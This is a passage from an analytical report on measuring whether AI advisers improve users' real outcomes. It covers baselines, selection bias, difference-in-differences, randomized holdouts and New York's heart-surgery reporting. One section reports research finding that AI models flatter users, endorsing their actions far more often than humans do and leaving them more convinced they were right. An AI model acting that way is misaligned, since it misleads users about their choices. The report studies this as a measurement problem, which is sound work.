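| Total points | Score if she read the questions herself | Score if someone read them to her |
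|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 19 | 21 |
| 12 | 40 | 42 |
| 15 | 44 | 45 |
| 39 | 81 | 85 |
| 40 | 86 | 91 |

In the CFPB's worked example, a respondent under 62 fills in the form herself. Her ten answers earn 12 points, which convert to a score of 40. If a year later she is "sometimes" behind with her finances instead of "always", she gains two points, and if she could handle a major expense "somewhat" instead of "very little", she gains one more. Her total would then be 15 and her score 44.

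The CFPB warns that small changes like this may not reflect a real change in well-being. An average across thousands of users is steadier, but a publisher can still introduce errors. If it surveyed people online at the start and by telephone a year later, but scored both surveys with the online column, someone with 12 points at follow-up would score 40 instead of 42, an error half the size of the four-point improvement.

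The scale also can't replace financial records. Scores correlate strongly with credit scores and material hardship, but CFPB guidance for consumers notes that two people in the same circumstances can have very different scores. Several of the scale's statements concern feelings, such as "My finances control my life", so an assistant that was good at reassuring people might raise their scores without reducing their debts. Answers can also change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, cites evidence that people get used to their circumstances, so early gains in how they feel may not last. A report that put the scale next to credit records would show whether users felt better, were better off financially, or both.

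### Who decides what is good for the user?

One answer is that the user should decide which outcomes count when she asks for advice. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else can. The woman with the credit cards might want to repay her brother before a card that charges 30% interest, because she cares more about the relationship than the interest. A debt specialist who looked only at her balances would call this a mistake. Overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism, and an outcome report that counted only her interest payments would be mildly paternalistic.

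Even if we respect her choice, it isn't good evidence about the advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. Someone who mainly wants to be heard may be choosing well, but her choice doesn't show whether she would benefit from acting on what the AI told her.

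The user could instead judge the advice after she has seen what happened. *Position* includes reduced regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs among the outcomes that can emerge days or weeks after a conversation. But outcome bias may lead her to blame sound advice for bad luck. The adviser may also have changed her standards. Participants in the sycophancy experiments came away more convinced that they were right. If that conviction lasted, someone who lost a friend over the dispute might still approve of the advice a year later.

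Experts are harder to flatter than users, and they can spot harms that users don't see, such as fees that gradually reduce a pension. But they also have their own preferences. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional financial advisers chose portfolios for fictional wealthy clients. The advisers showed signs of projecting their own preferences onto the clients, especially when they recommended riskier portfolios. If they had been grading an AI's advice, they might have marked it down for not matching the level of risk they preferred.

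Asking users to state their goals before they first use the adviser avoids many of these problems. The woman might write that she wants to clear the smaller card by Christmas and keep up with her rent. A researcher can check both later, and neither her mood after the conversation nor a specialist's taste affects the result. But goals are hard to compare between people, since one user may aim to save £200 and another to buy a house, and users can't set goals about dangers they have never heard of. People also abandon goals for good reasons. If the woman gives up on clearing the card because she has left her job to retrain, a simple count of goals met would record a failure.

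The most defensible choice is probably to report progress on users' own goals alongside a short list of serious harms chosen by experts, such as new arrears or an avoidable hospital admission. Few users would dispute that these harms are bad for them, so the risk of paternalism is small. Satisfaction is still worth reporting, but as a separate figure and not as evidence of benefit.

Publishing outcomes is not paternalistic in itself, since users remain free to ignore the report. But if firms start training their systems to do well on the published measure, the systems will push every user towards the outcome it measures, including the woman who would rather repay her brother first. This is a good reason to publish several outcomes without combining them into one score.

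### Choosing the baseline

Choosing an outcome does not settle what to compare it with. In an invented example, landlords are withholding tenants' deposits, and the outcome is whether a tenant gets the deposit back within three months. The groups being compared are otherwise alike. Of every 100 tenants who use a certain AI adviser, 50 get their deposits back in that time.

| Baseline | Tenants who succeed, per 100 | Difference made by the AI adviser |
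|---|---|---|
| No help | 30 | +20 |
| Usual sources, such as web search and friends | 42 | +8 |
| Another AI | 52 | −2 |
| An average professional | 55 | −5 |
| A good professional | 70 | −20 |

Depending on the baseline, the firm could truthfully advertise that its adviser helps 20 more tenants in every 100 recover their money, and a critic could truthfully reply that it costs 20 in every 100 their deposits. Comparing the adviser with "no help" shows whether it does any good, while comparing it with "usual sources" shows whether it improves on what people already do. Another AI is the useful comparison for someone choosing between apps. A professional is the right baseline for a council thinking of replacing its housing advisers with the AI, and comparison with a good professional shows how much room there is for improvement.

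For a particular user, the alternative is whatever she would have done without the AI. Many people can't afford a professional, live too far from one or couldn't get an appointment before their deadline. If a tenant in that position has a 30% chance of a good outcome without help and a 50% chance with the AI, she should use it, even if a good housing adviser would have served her better. In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, the economist Taha Choukhmane similarly notes that many of the people who would benefit from financial advice "don't have a lot of resources".

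The users of a popular adviser will have a mixture of alternatives. Suppose a share $p$ of the tenants would otherwise have seen an average professional and the rest would have had no help. The AI's effect per 100 tenants is then

$$20(1-p) - 5p = 20 - 25p.$$

If the share of users who would otherwise have seen a professional, $p$, is one in ten, the AI helps 17.5 more tenants per 100 recover their deposits. It does harm on balance only if $p$ is more than 80%. If the professionals it displaces are good, the effect is $20 - 40p$ tenants per 100, and the threshold falls to 50%. A publisher therefore needs to ask new users, before they form an opinion of the AI, what they would have done without it.

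A "no help" baseline needs care for two reasons. First, people without professional advice rarely do nothing. Most of the control group in Bean and colleagues' trial, for example, used a search engine or a trusted health site. Second, the AI can change the baseline. If a council closes its advice centre because tenants now have an app, more of the app's users will have no other help. The app's measured benefit will then rise, even though tenants as a group may be worse off.

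Even a baseline of "usual sources" depends on which people supply it. Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with human responses, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one part of the comparison, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases and humans in none, because the researchers had selected Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which would make any AI look sycophantic beside them. But Cheng and colleagues report similar results with paid online raters as the baseline. Maier's own experiment also supports the general finding, since the AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of its conversations and human advisers did so in 47% of theirs.

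Reddit can also supply a more demanding baseline. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help with self-discipline and collected the top-voted reply to each, along with a reply that had scored higher than 90% of the others. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared these with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models' replies above even the top-voted ones, and the gap was wider when they considered likely long-term benefit. But the raters were only predicting that benefit, and nobody checked whether the people who asked became more disciplined.

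### Comparisons with professionals

Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, show how much a comparison can depend on what the human doctors are allowed to use. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations in which a doctor or an AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. In that first version, the AI was right in about 85% of cases and experienced physicians in 20%. But as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports, the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which few doctors would do with a baffling case.

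The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 has a fairer baseline: physicians who could use reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports 83% accuracy for the system and 36% for these physicians. Physicians without those materials scored 22%, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026). Letting doctors look things up therefore cut the AI's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. On cases from emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

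These large differences make it very likely that the system would outperform a generalist working alone on such cases. However, specialists or teams usually handle patients like these, and Microsoft did not include them in the comparison. The test also measured only answers, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

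The King's College London study shows that the price of the baseline can also change the result. Its 190 advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients, and most models were more cautious than the humans. The study estimated that £100,000 invested for 20 years would grow to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation, but to £189,100, or £41,600 less, under that of the most cautious model. The extra caution brought little reduction in long-term volatility.

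Human advisers charge for their work, though. Over 20 years, the human recommendation turns £100,000 into £230,700, or about 4.27% growth a year, and the most cautious AI's turns it into £189,100, or about 3.24%. A human adviser who charges more than the difference, 1.03% a year, therefore leaves the client with less than that AI would. At a typical fee of 1%, the human recommendation comes to £190,300, and the advantage shrinks to £1,200. The study counted no fee for the AI. It measured only which portfolio each adviser picked, and calculated the wealth from that. A human adviser might also have stopped a nervous client from selling everything in a crash, which would not appear in these figures.

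Choukhmane's team compared AI advice with what people do without it. They asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for financial advice, gave these to recent models and simulated people following the answers from age 22 to 89. The advice generally led people to save more and diversify their investments. It was less good at handling setbacks. People who had lost their jobs were advised to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. Requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about 6% less wealth at 60 than requests from people who had. The simulated savers always followed the advice, so the results are best read as an estimate of what it could achieve.

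*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, a 2021 study by the economists Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, examined the accounts of Canadian advisers and their clients. The clients traded often, chased past returns and held expensive funds, and they did poorly after costs. The advisers invested their own money in much the same way, with similarly poor results.

| Study | Baseline for the advice | What the researchers measured |
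|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | General physicians working alone | Answers: diagnoses in simulated cases |
| King's Business School | 190 professional advisers | Answers: portfolio choices, with wealth calculated from them |
| Choukhmane's team | What people already do with their money | Answers: financial advice, with its effects simulated |
| Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero | Market benchmarks | Outcomes: returns on clients' real accounts |

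Only the Canadian study measured outcomes, and it involved no AI. It also can't show how the clients would have done without an adviser, and they might have invested even worse alone. But it does suggest that the average financial professional can be easy to outperform. An AI that simply recommended cheap, diversified funds and discouraged frequent trading might well do better. The study also suggests that disloyalty may not fully explain bad advice. These advisers made the same mistakes with their own savings, so most of them probably believed in their recommendations, and a rule against conflicts of interest would not have made them any better at advising.

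## How can the adviser's effect be separated from differences among users?

People mostly decide for themselves whether to use an AI adviser, and users differ from non-users. Users may be younger, richer or facing more serious problems, and any of these differences could affect their outcomes. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have on record, or follow both groups over time and compare how much each one changes. The most reliable approach is to assign the adviser at random.

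The notation of potential outcomes shows what a simple comparison mixes together. As before, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's outcomes with the adviser and with the baseline, and $W$ is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. Writing $E$ for an average,

$$\underbrace{E[Y \mid W=1]-E[Y \mid W=0]}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid W=1]}_{\text{effect on users}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid W=1]-E[Y(0)\mid W=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}.$$

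The adviser's effect on its users is how much their outcomes differ from what they would have been with the baseline. Selection bias is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had used the adviser.

Suppose a debt assistant's users owe an average of £5,200 after a year, and non-users owe £4,800. If the users started in worse trouble and would have owed £5,700 without the assistant, it reduced their debt by £500. The £400 gap between users and non-users is then the sum of the assistant's effect (−£500) and the selection bias (+£900). Nobody can observe the £5,700, so every method of separating the effect from the selection bias has to estimate it.

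The bias can also make an adviser look better than it is. A budgeting app that attracts people who already track their spending will look good almost regardless of the advice it gives.

### Adjusting for severity

In another invented example, an AI adviser and a human adviser each handle 1,000 cases. Most of the AI's cases are mild and most of the human's are severe.

| | AI: cases | AI: bad outcomes | Human: cases | Human: bad outcomes |
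|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 27 (3%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Severe | 100 | 25 (25%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) |

Overall, the AI's cases go badly less than a third as often as the human's, even though the AI does worse with both mild and severe cases. It looks better only because it sees so few severe cases. The Penda trial's raw and adjusted figures probably disagreed for a similar reason.

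A publisher who has recorded severity can correct for it by asking how many of the AI's cases would have gone badly at the human's rates:

$$900 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.20 = 18 + 20 = 38.$$

In fact 52 went badly. The observed-to-expected ratio is 52/38, or 1.37, so the AI had 37% more bad outcomes than the human would be expected to have with the same cases. A ratio of 1 would mean the two did equally well.

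The observed gap, 5.2 − 16.4 = −11.2 percentage points, is the sum of the AI's effect on its own users, 5.2 − 3.8 = +1.4 points, and the selection bias, 3.8 − 16.4 = −12.6 points. The selection bias is nine times as large as the effect and in the opposite direction.

The ratio of 1.37 applies only to the AI's current mix of cases. If the AI took over the human's cases, 206 would go badly instead of 164, a ratio of 1.26. So when two advisers have very different users, comparing their ratios can be misleading, even if each ratio is correct.

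Real cases don't fall neatly into two groups, so publishers use a statistical model to estimate each person's risk of a bad outcome with the baseline. They then add up the risks to get the expected number of bad outcomes, as New York State does for deaths after heart surgery.

If nobody records severity, the publisher has only the bottom row of the table. At the human's overall rate, 164 of the AI's cases would have gone badly, so the ratio is 52/164, or 0.32, and the AI seems to prevent two thirds of bad outcomes. Collecting more cases would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

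Recording severity fairly well may not be enough either. Suppose that, for both advisers, one in ten severe cases is recorded as mild. The human's "mild" group now contains 280 cases, of which 20 went badly, a rate of 7.1% instead of 2%. The AI's expected number of bad outcomes rises to 83, and the ratio falls to 0.63. The AI is 37% worse than the human but now looks 37% better. If only one severe case in forty were misrecorded, the two would look about equal. The example is extreme because the two sets of cases are so different, but people may well take mild problems to a chatbot and serious ones to a professional.

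AI companies also have difficulty recording severity accurately. A human debt adviser can go through a client's bank statements, but a chatbot often has only what the user types, and in Bean and colleagues' experiment people often left out symptoms. If the AI's records understate severity and the human's don't, the error instead makes the AI look worse than it is. If half of the AI's severe cases are recorded as mild and the human's records are accurate, the expected number drops to 29 and the ratio rises to 1.79.

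### Comparing changes over time

Some differences between users and non-users never appear in any record. If they stay constant, researchers can cancel them out by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\left(\bar Y^{\,\text{users}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\,\text{users}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(\bar Y^{\,\text{others}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\,\text{others}}_{\text{before}}\right).$$

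The $11,300 benefit reported for American credit counselling is a difference of this kind.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the adviser, users' average outcome would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. The groups can start at different levels, but the assumption fails if people turn to the adviser just as their lives are changing. Someone who asks for help in the week he loses his job would have fallen further into debt than his neighbours anyway, but the method would count the extra debt as an effect of the adviser.

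*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study AI advice and real trades. The data came from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' later trades and holdings. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds, which track a whole market, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes this as a rise of about 23% in the index-fund share of new purchases, which implies an increase from roughly 33% to 41%.

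Investors began using the assistant at different times, which made a staggered design possible. Someone who started in March can be compared, until September, with someone who started in September. Both eventually choose to use the AI, so they are probably more alike than a user and someone who never does. Researchers can also check whether future users were moving into index funds faster than other investors before they started. Gupta reports that they were not, and that the change appeared in the month people started using the AI and was still there nine months later.

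Staggered designs can give wrong estimates if researchers compare people who start later with people who have already started. Suppose the assistant raises everyone's index-fund share by 4 points at first and by a total of 8 points after six months. When the September group starts, its share rises by 4 points, but the March group's share also rises by 4 points as its gain grows from 4 to 8. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero. The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method in 2021 that avoids this by comparing each group of starters only with people who have not started. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper on AI in financial markets, adopts their method for this reason.

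None of this explains why a person starts using the assistant in a particular month. An investor who decides to sort out her finances might open the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week, and she might have bought the fund without it. Her earlier trades would show no sign of the change, and the assistant would seem to have an immediate effect, as it did in Baldinger's data.

A change at Mezzi provides a second test. In December 2025 the company rewrote its assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to recommend specific investments, then reversed the change in January. According to Gupta, the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by 8. Investors didn't choose those dates, so this is good evidence that the AI's recommendations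 influence what people buy.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the 7.6-point estimate, because it compares versions of the assistant with each other rather than the assistant with no assistant. The two changes also don't match well, since purchases moved by 8 points both when recommendations rose by 15 points and when they fell by 27. Many Americans also rearrange their investments for tax reasons around the new year, which could have affected purchases.

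### Expected returns and money earned

Baldinger measured the benefit to investors as a fall in "return loss", the expected return that an investor gives up, at a given level of risk, by being poorly diversified. If an investor's handful of shares has an expected return of 6% a year, and a diversified portfolio with the same risk has an expected return of 8%, her return loss is 2 percentage points. Among the assistant's users, return loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points, or $4,300 a year on $1 million. It fell by an average of 1.01 percentage points among those with less diversified portfolios.

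But return loss is a modelled expectation, so it could have fallen even if users ended up with less money because the shares they avoided had risen sharply that year. Baldinger had good reason to use it, since market returns over a few months are largely luck. The result is best read as evidence that people held portfolios that finance theory considers better, not that they earned more.

Readers can easily miss that distinction. In *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, said that the AI's recommendations had led to "a roughly 15% improvement in risk adjusted returns". Most readers would take that to mean gains in users' actual accounts.

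Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger discloses unpaid contract work for the company and no financial interest in it. Gupta chairs Baldinger's dissertation committee, so the favourable account in *Your Portfolio on AI* is not an independent review. According to Prior, the typical Mezzi customer is between 40 and 70 and worth over $1 million, so the finding may not apply to someone with two overdue credit cards and nothing to invest.

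### Letting chance decide

A randomized trial assigns users at random to get the adviser or not. The average $Y(0)$ is then the same in both groups apart from luck, so the selection bias is close to zero and the observed gap estimates the adviser's effect. This holds even when users differ in ways that nobody has measured or thought of, such as a sudden resolve to sort out their finances.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, show how random assignment can isolate the effect of AI advice. In July 2026 they randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group received information about past inflation, another talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their spending, a third did both, and the last did neither. This design let them separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the information. The AI mostly recommended cutting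 back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Comparing people who already ask AI about their budgets with people who don't could not have shown this, because those who ask probably watch their spending more closely anyway.

A firm with a product already on the market can instead use a holdout, a small group of randomly chosen people who don't get the product or one of its features. A holdout can run for years, so it suits regular outcome reports better than a single trial does. It also doesn't need to be large. If about 5% of people have a bad outcome, keeping 20,000 people off an adviser with a million users would measure its effect to within about 0.3 percentage points. But people in the holdout may use a rival's chatbot. The firm then learns only how much its adviser adds beyond other available AI, which may be very little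 even if AI advice in general helps people a great deal.

Accidents can create something similar. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used ChatGPT outages to study the chatbot's influence on small investors, and found signs that they disagreed more about individual shares during outages. Investors don't choose when an outage happens, so the comparison avoids much of the usual selection bias. But outages are too short to show how a year of advice affects investors' savings.

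Often nobody can control who uses an adviser, but a researcher can still randomly choose whom to encourage, perhaps with an invitation or a free subscription. This is an encouragement design. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in uptake gives the effect of using the adviser:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{encouraged}}-\bar Y_{\text{not encouraged}}}{\text{uptake}_{\text{encouraged}}-\text{uptake}_{\text{not encouraged}}}.$$

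Suppose 60% of people invited to use a debt adviser do so, compared with 20% of people not invited, and 52% of the invited group clear their arrears, compared with 50% of the others. Of every 100 people invited, 40 use the adviser because of the invitation. If the invitation affects outcomes only by getting people to use the adviser, the 2 extra people who clear their arrears must be among those 40. The adviser therefore raises those 40 people's chance of clearing their arrears by 2/40, or 5 percentage points.

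The estimate applies only to people whose use depends on the invitation, not to those who would have signed up anyway or those who ignored the offer. It also assumes that the invitation didn't put anyone off the adviser and affected outcomes only through use of the adviser. If the invitation also reminded people to pay their bills, and that reminder raised the success rate by 1 point, the division would inflate the error to 2.5 points.

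Weak encouragement also means that a study needs more people. With an uptake difference of 0.4, it needs about six times as many as a trial in which everyone does as assigned, because it has to detect a difference of 2 points instead of 5. Pleasence and Balmer's debt-advice trial, which randomized only the offer of advice, faced the same problem.

### How well adjustment reproduces randomized results

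Most publishers of outcome reports will have to rely on adjustment at least some of the time, because they can't control who uses an adviser. Researchers can test how well adjustment works by taking a completed experiment, ignoring its control group, and checking whether adjustment gives the same result as the experiment did.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) studied 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Moakler worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta. The typical experiment ran for 30 days and included about 7.3 million users. Facebook had randomly chosen which users could see an advertiser's campaign, but only 77% of those eligible saw it. The other 23% could have stood in for a control group if there had been no experiment.

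The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests and past purchases. They tried two methods of adjustment. Propensity score matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, then compares people who had similar chances. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then tests whether the errors in the two sets of predictions are related.

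The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which seeing the ads increased each action.

| Action | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method's estimate was nearly five times too high, and matching's was almost thirteen times too high. In the published version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report a median error of 62 percentage points for these final steps, where the median true lift was 6%. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues had reached a similarly discouraging conclusion in 2019 from 15 Facebook experiments.

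Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone sees the ad is unrelated to how that person would have behaved without it. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. On Facebook, an auction determines which ad each person sees, based partly on predictions of who is likely to respond. The platform doesn't keep all the information used in each auction, so later analysis can't fully correct for differences between people who saw the ad and people who didn't. Gordon and colleagues call this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'"

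No auction decides who uses an AI adviser, so we can't use the Facebook errors to estimate how large the errors would be for one. But the reason someone opens a chatbot on a particular evening, such as a letter from a bailiff, is also likely to be missing from the data and closely related to what happens to them next. Adjusting for five thousand other facts about that person may not make up for the missing reason.

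Adjustment has done better with drugs. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers looked for similar patients in the claims and copied the trial's treatments, outcomes and timing as closely as the data allowed. The correlation between the trial results and the claims results, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.93 for the studies that could copy the trial closely and 0.53 for the 16 that could not, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* Some trials treated patients in ways that ordinary doctors seldom do, so the claims could not provide a good match.

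Outcome reports would probably fall short of the 0.93. The researchers chose trials that insurance claims had a reasonable chance of reproducing, and they did the analysis separating close copies from loose ones after the fact. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review of 106 pairs of trials and emulations, found only moderate agreement, though agreement was stronger when the designs matched more closely.

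Good agreement on average can also hide large errors in individual studies. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews and found that non-randomized studies gave estimates only slightly lower than trials did, with a median ratio of 0.92. Yet 43.2% of the comparisons differed by a large margin, and in 17.6% the two methods differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Someone deciding whether to trust a report on one AI adviser needs the figure for that adviser to be right, and errors in reports on other advisers won't cancel out an error in it.

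Drugs may be easier partly because some of these trials compared two drugs for the same condition. Patients on either drug have the same illness and have gone to a doctor about it, so they are already alike in important ways. Publishers could apply this to AI by comparing people who took similar problems to one of two advisers in the same month. That should produce less selection bias than a comparison with people who never asked for help. It would show which adviser served its users better, but not whether either was better than having no adviser.

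### Switching, second-hand advice and changing models

People who don't use the adviser being studied can easily use another chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Baldinger cites surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. Many of the Mezzi investors who had not yet tried its assistant were therefore probably using another AI, so the 7.6 points may understate the effect of AI advice compared with no AI at all.

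In an encouragement design, the gap in outcomes between the groups shrinks when people in the comparison group also use AI. Suppose using any AI adviser raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 points, and a trial offers one product to a random half of its participants. If 90% of that half and 50% of the others end up using some AI, the gap between the groups will be only 2 points. A council deciding whether to pay for the product needs that 2-point figure, but the 5-point effect is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether AI advice works at all.

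Users who switch advisers can also distort the figures. If 20 of an adviser's 100 users do badly and 12 of them leave for a rival, only 8 of the remaining 88 have done badly, so the share who did badly seems to fall from 20% to 9%. The remedy is to count users under the adviser they started with, even if they leave, which requires keeping in touch with former users.

People who never use AI can still receive its advice second-hand, from a husband who asked ChatGPT about the mortgage or a human adviser who drafts letters with it. If they benefit from that advice, comparing them with users understates the AI's benefit. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* treats any measured effect among investment funds as a lower bound, on the grounds that spillovers between funds shrink the gap in this way. But if funds with AI profit at the expense of funds without it, the comparison group does worse than it otherwise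 would, and the gap overstates the benefit. The same could happen with job applications, where users who get interviews with an AI's help may displace other applicants. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing whole households or towns, so that most of the spillover stays within one group.

The adviser may also change during the study. Mezzi's assistant received new instructions twice within about two months, and Gupta notes that newer models made better use of investors' portfolio data. In a staggered design, people who start early spend their first months with an older model than people who start late, so a difference between the two groups may come from the model rather than the people.

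Model releases can sometimes help researchers, because users don't control when they happen. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* proposes comparing investment funds before and after major releases, according to how much each fund already relied on analysing text. Funds that relied on it heavily should respond most to a better language model, while other events in the same month may affect all funds more evenly. The firm behind an AI adviser could get a cleaner comparison by giving each new model to a random half of its users first. After a few months it would know whether the new model served people better than the old one, though it would still need a holdout group with no adviser to learn whether either model was better than nothing.

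## What did publishing surgeons' and hospitals' results do?

In 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and the rates fell quickly. Publication may have saved lives, but deaths also fell in a state that published nothing. Researchers also disagree about whether surgeons improved their figures partly by avoiding the sickest patients. Few patients or referring doctors seem to have used the reports, so any benefit probably came from hospitals and surgeons reacting to their own results.

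### How the New York reports work

A clinical registry records every patient who has a particular illness or treatment, using the same definitions at every hospital. In bypass surgery, the surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. The operation suits a registry well because it has a date, death is an unmistakable outcome, and doctors know much about which patients are at risk.

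The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes how the department collects and checks its data. Hospitals send it about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure, along with details of the operation and the surgeon. The department looks for risk factors that a hospital reports unusually often, compares the data with its other databases and checks a sample of medical records. It then searches death records for patients who died within 30 days of surgery. Of the 130 deaths among 8,356 bypass patients in 2015, about 25 happened after the patient had left hospital, so counting only deaths before discharge would have missed nearly a fifth of them.

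The department then uses a statistical model to work out each hospital's observed-to-expected ratio, and multiplies it by the state's death rate to turn it back into a percentage:

$$\text{risk-adjusted rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{expected rate}}\times\text{state rate}.$$

At Westchester Medical Center, for example, 4 of 149 patients died in 2015, a rate of 2.68%, compared with 1.56% statewide. Its patients were sicker than average, with an expected death rate of 2.15%, so its risk-adjusted rate was 2.68 ÷ 2.15 × 1.56 = 1.94%, much closer to the state's. The department has published such figures for hospitals since December 1990 and for individual surgeons since 1992.

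### Why small hospitals can't be ranked

University Hospital Upstate did 31 bypass operations in 2015, and one patient died. Its risk-adjusted death rate was 4.75%, the second highest of the state's 38 hospitals. If that patient had lived, the rate would have been zero, tied for the lowest. The department's 95% confidence interval for the hospital runs from 0.06% to 26.44%, which is consistent with either very good or very bad surgery.

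A funnel plot makes this kind of uncertainty visible. Each hospital is a dot, with its number of cases along the bottom and its death rate up the side. A horizontal line marks the overall rate, $p$, and two curves show how far a hospital with $n$ cases could easily stray from that line by luck:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The curves are far apart for small hospitals and draw together as $n$ grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. With New York's 2015 rate of 1.56%, and patients of average risk, about 95% of hospitals with the same underlying death rate would fall within these limits:

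| Cases | Range due to luck |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% to 4.0% |
| 500 | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| 5,000 | 1.2% to 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.54% to 1.58% |

The formula is only approximate for small hospitals, but it shows why a league table misleads. Readers of the plot look for dots outside the funnel and ignore the order of those inside it.

New York publishes confidence intervals instead of a funnel plot, and they lead to the same conclusion. In 2015, only one hospital, University Hospital in Brooklyn, differed clearly from the state rate. Six of its 36 patients died, when the model predicted fewer than one death. Luck alone would produce a result that bad about once in 8,000 times.

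Less extreme problems are easy to miss. A hospital with twice the state's death rate would need about 620 operations to have an 80% chance of standing out, and the busiest hospital in New York did 481 that year. Pooling several years of results makes such problems easier to detect. According to Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997), the state's report on 1992 to 1994 listed only surgeons who had done more than 200 bypasses over the three years. But pooling can also delay the discovery that a surgeon's results have recently worsened.

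### Did the reports reduce deaths?

Edward Hannan and colleagues examined all 57,187 bypass patients in New York from 1989, when the state began collecting the data, to 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). It fell among providers that had started with good, middling and poor results. Hannan is a consultant to the committee that advises the state on the reports, so he was helping to assess a programme he worked on.

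The New York evidence was also a before-and-after comparison, from a time when bypass surgery was improving elsewhere. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali and colleagues (1997) measured risk-adjusted deaths in 1990, 1992 and 1994 in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting, and found a fall similar to New York's. The publicity in New York may have influenced Massachusetts surgeons, but the simplest explanation is that much of New York's improvement would have happened without published results.

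A national comparison is more favourable to the reports. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. If New York had followed the national trend, its 1992 death rate would have been 81% of the 1987 rate instead of 67%, so the actual rate was about 17% lower than the trend would have predicted. That is a worthwhile difference, though much smaller than 41%, and the reports can't have caused any part of it that came before 1989.

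### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

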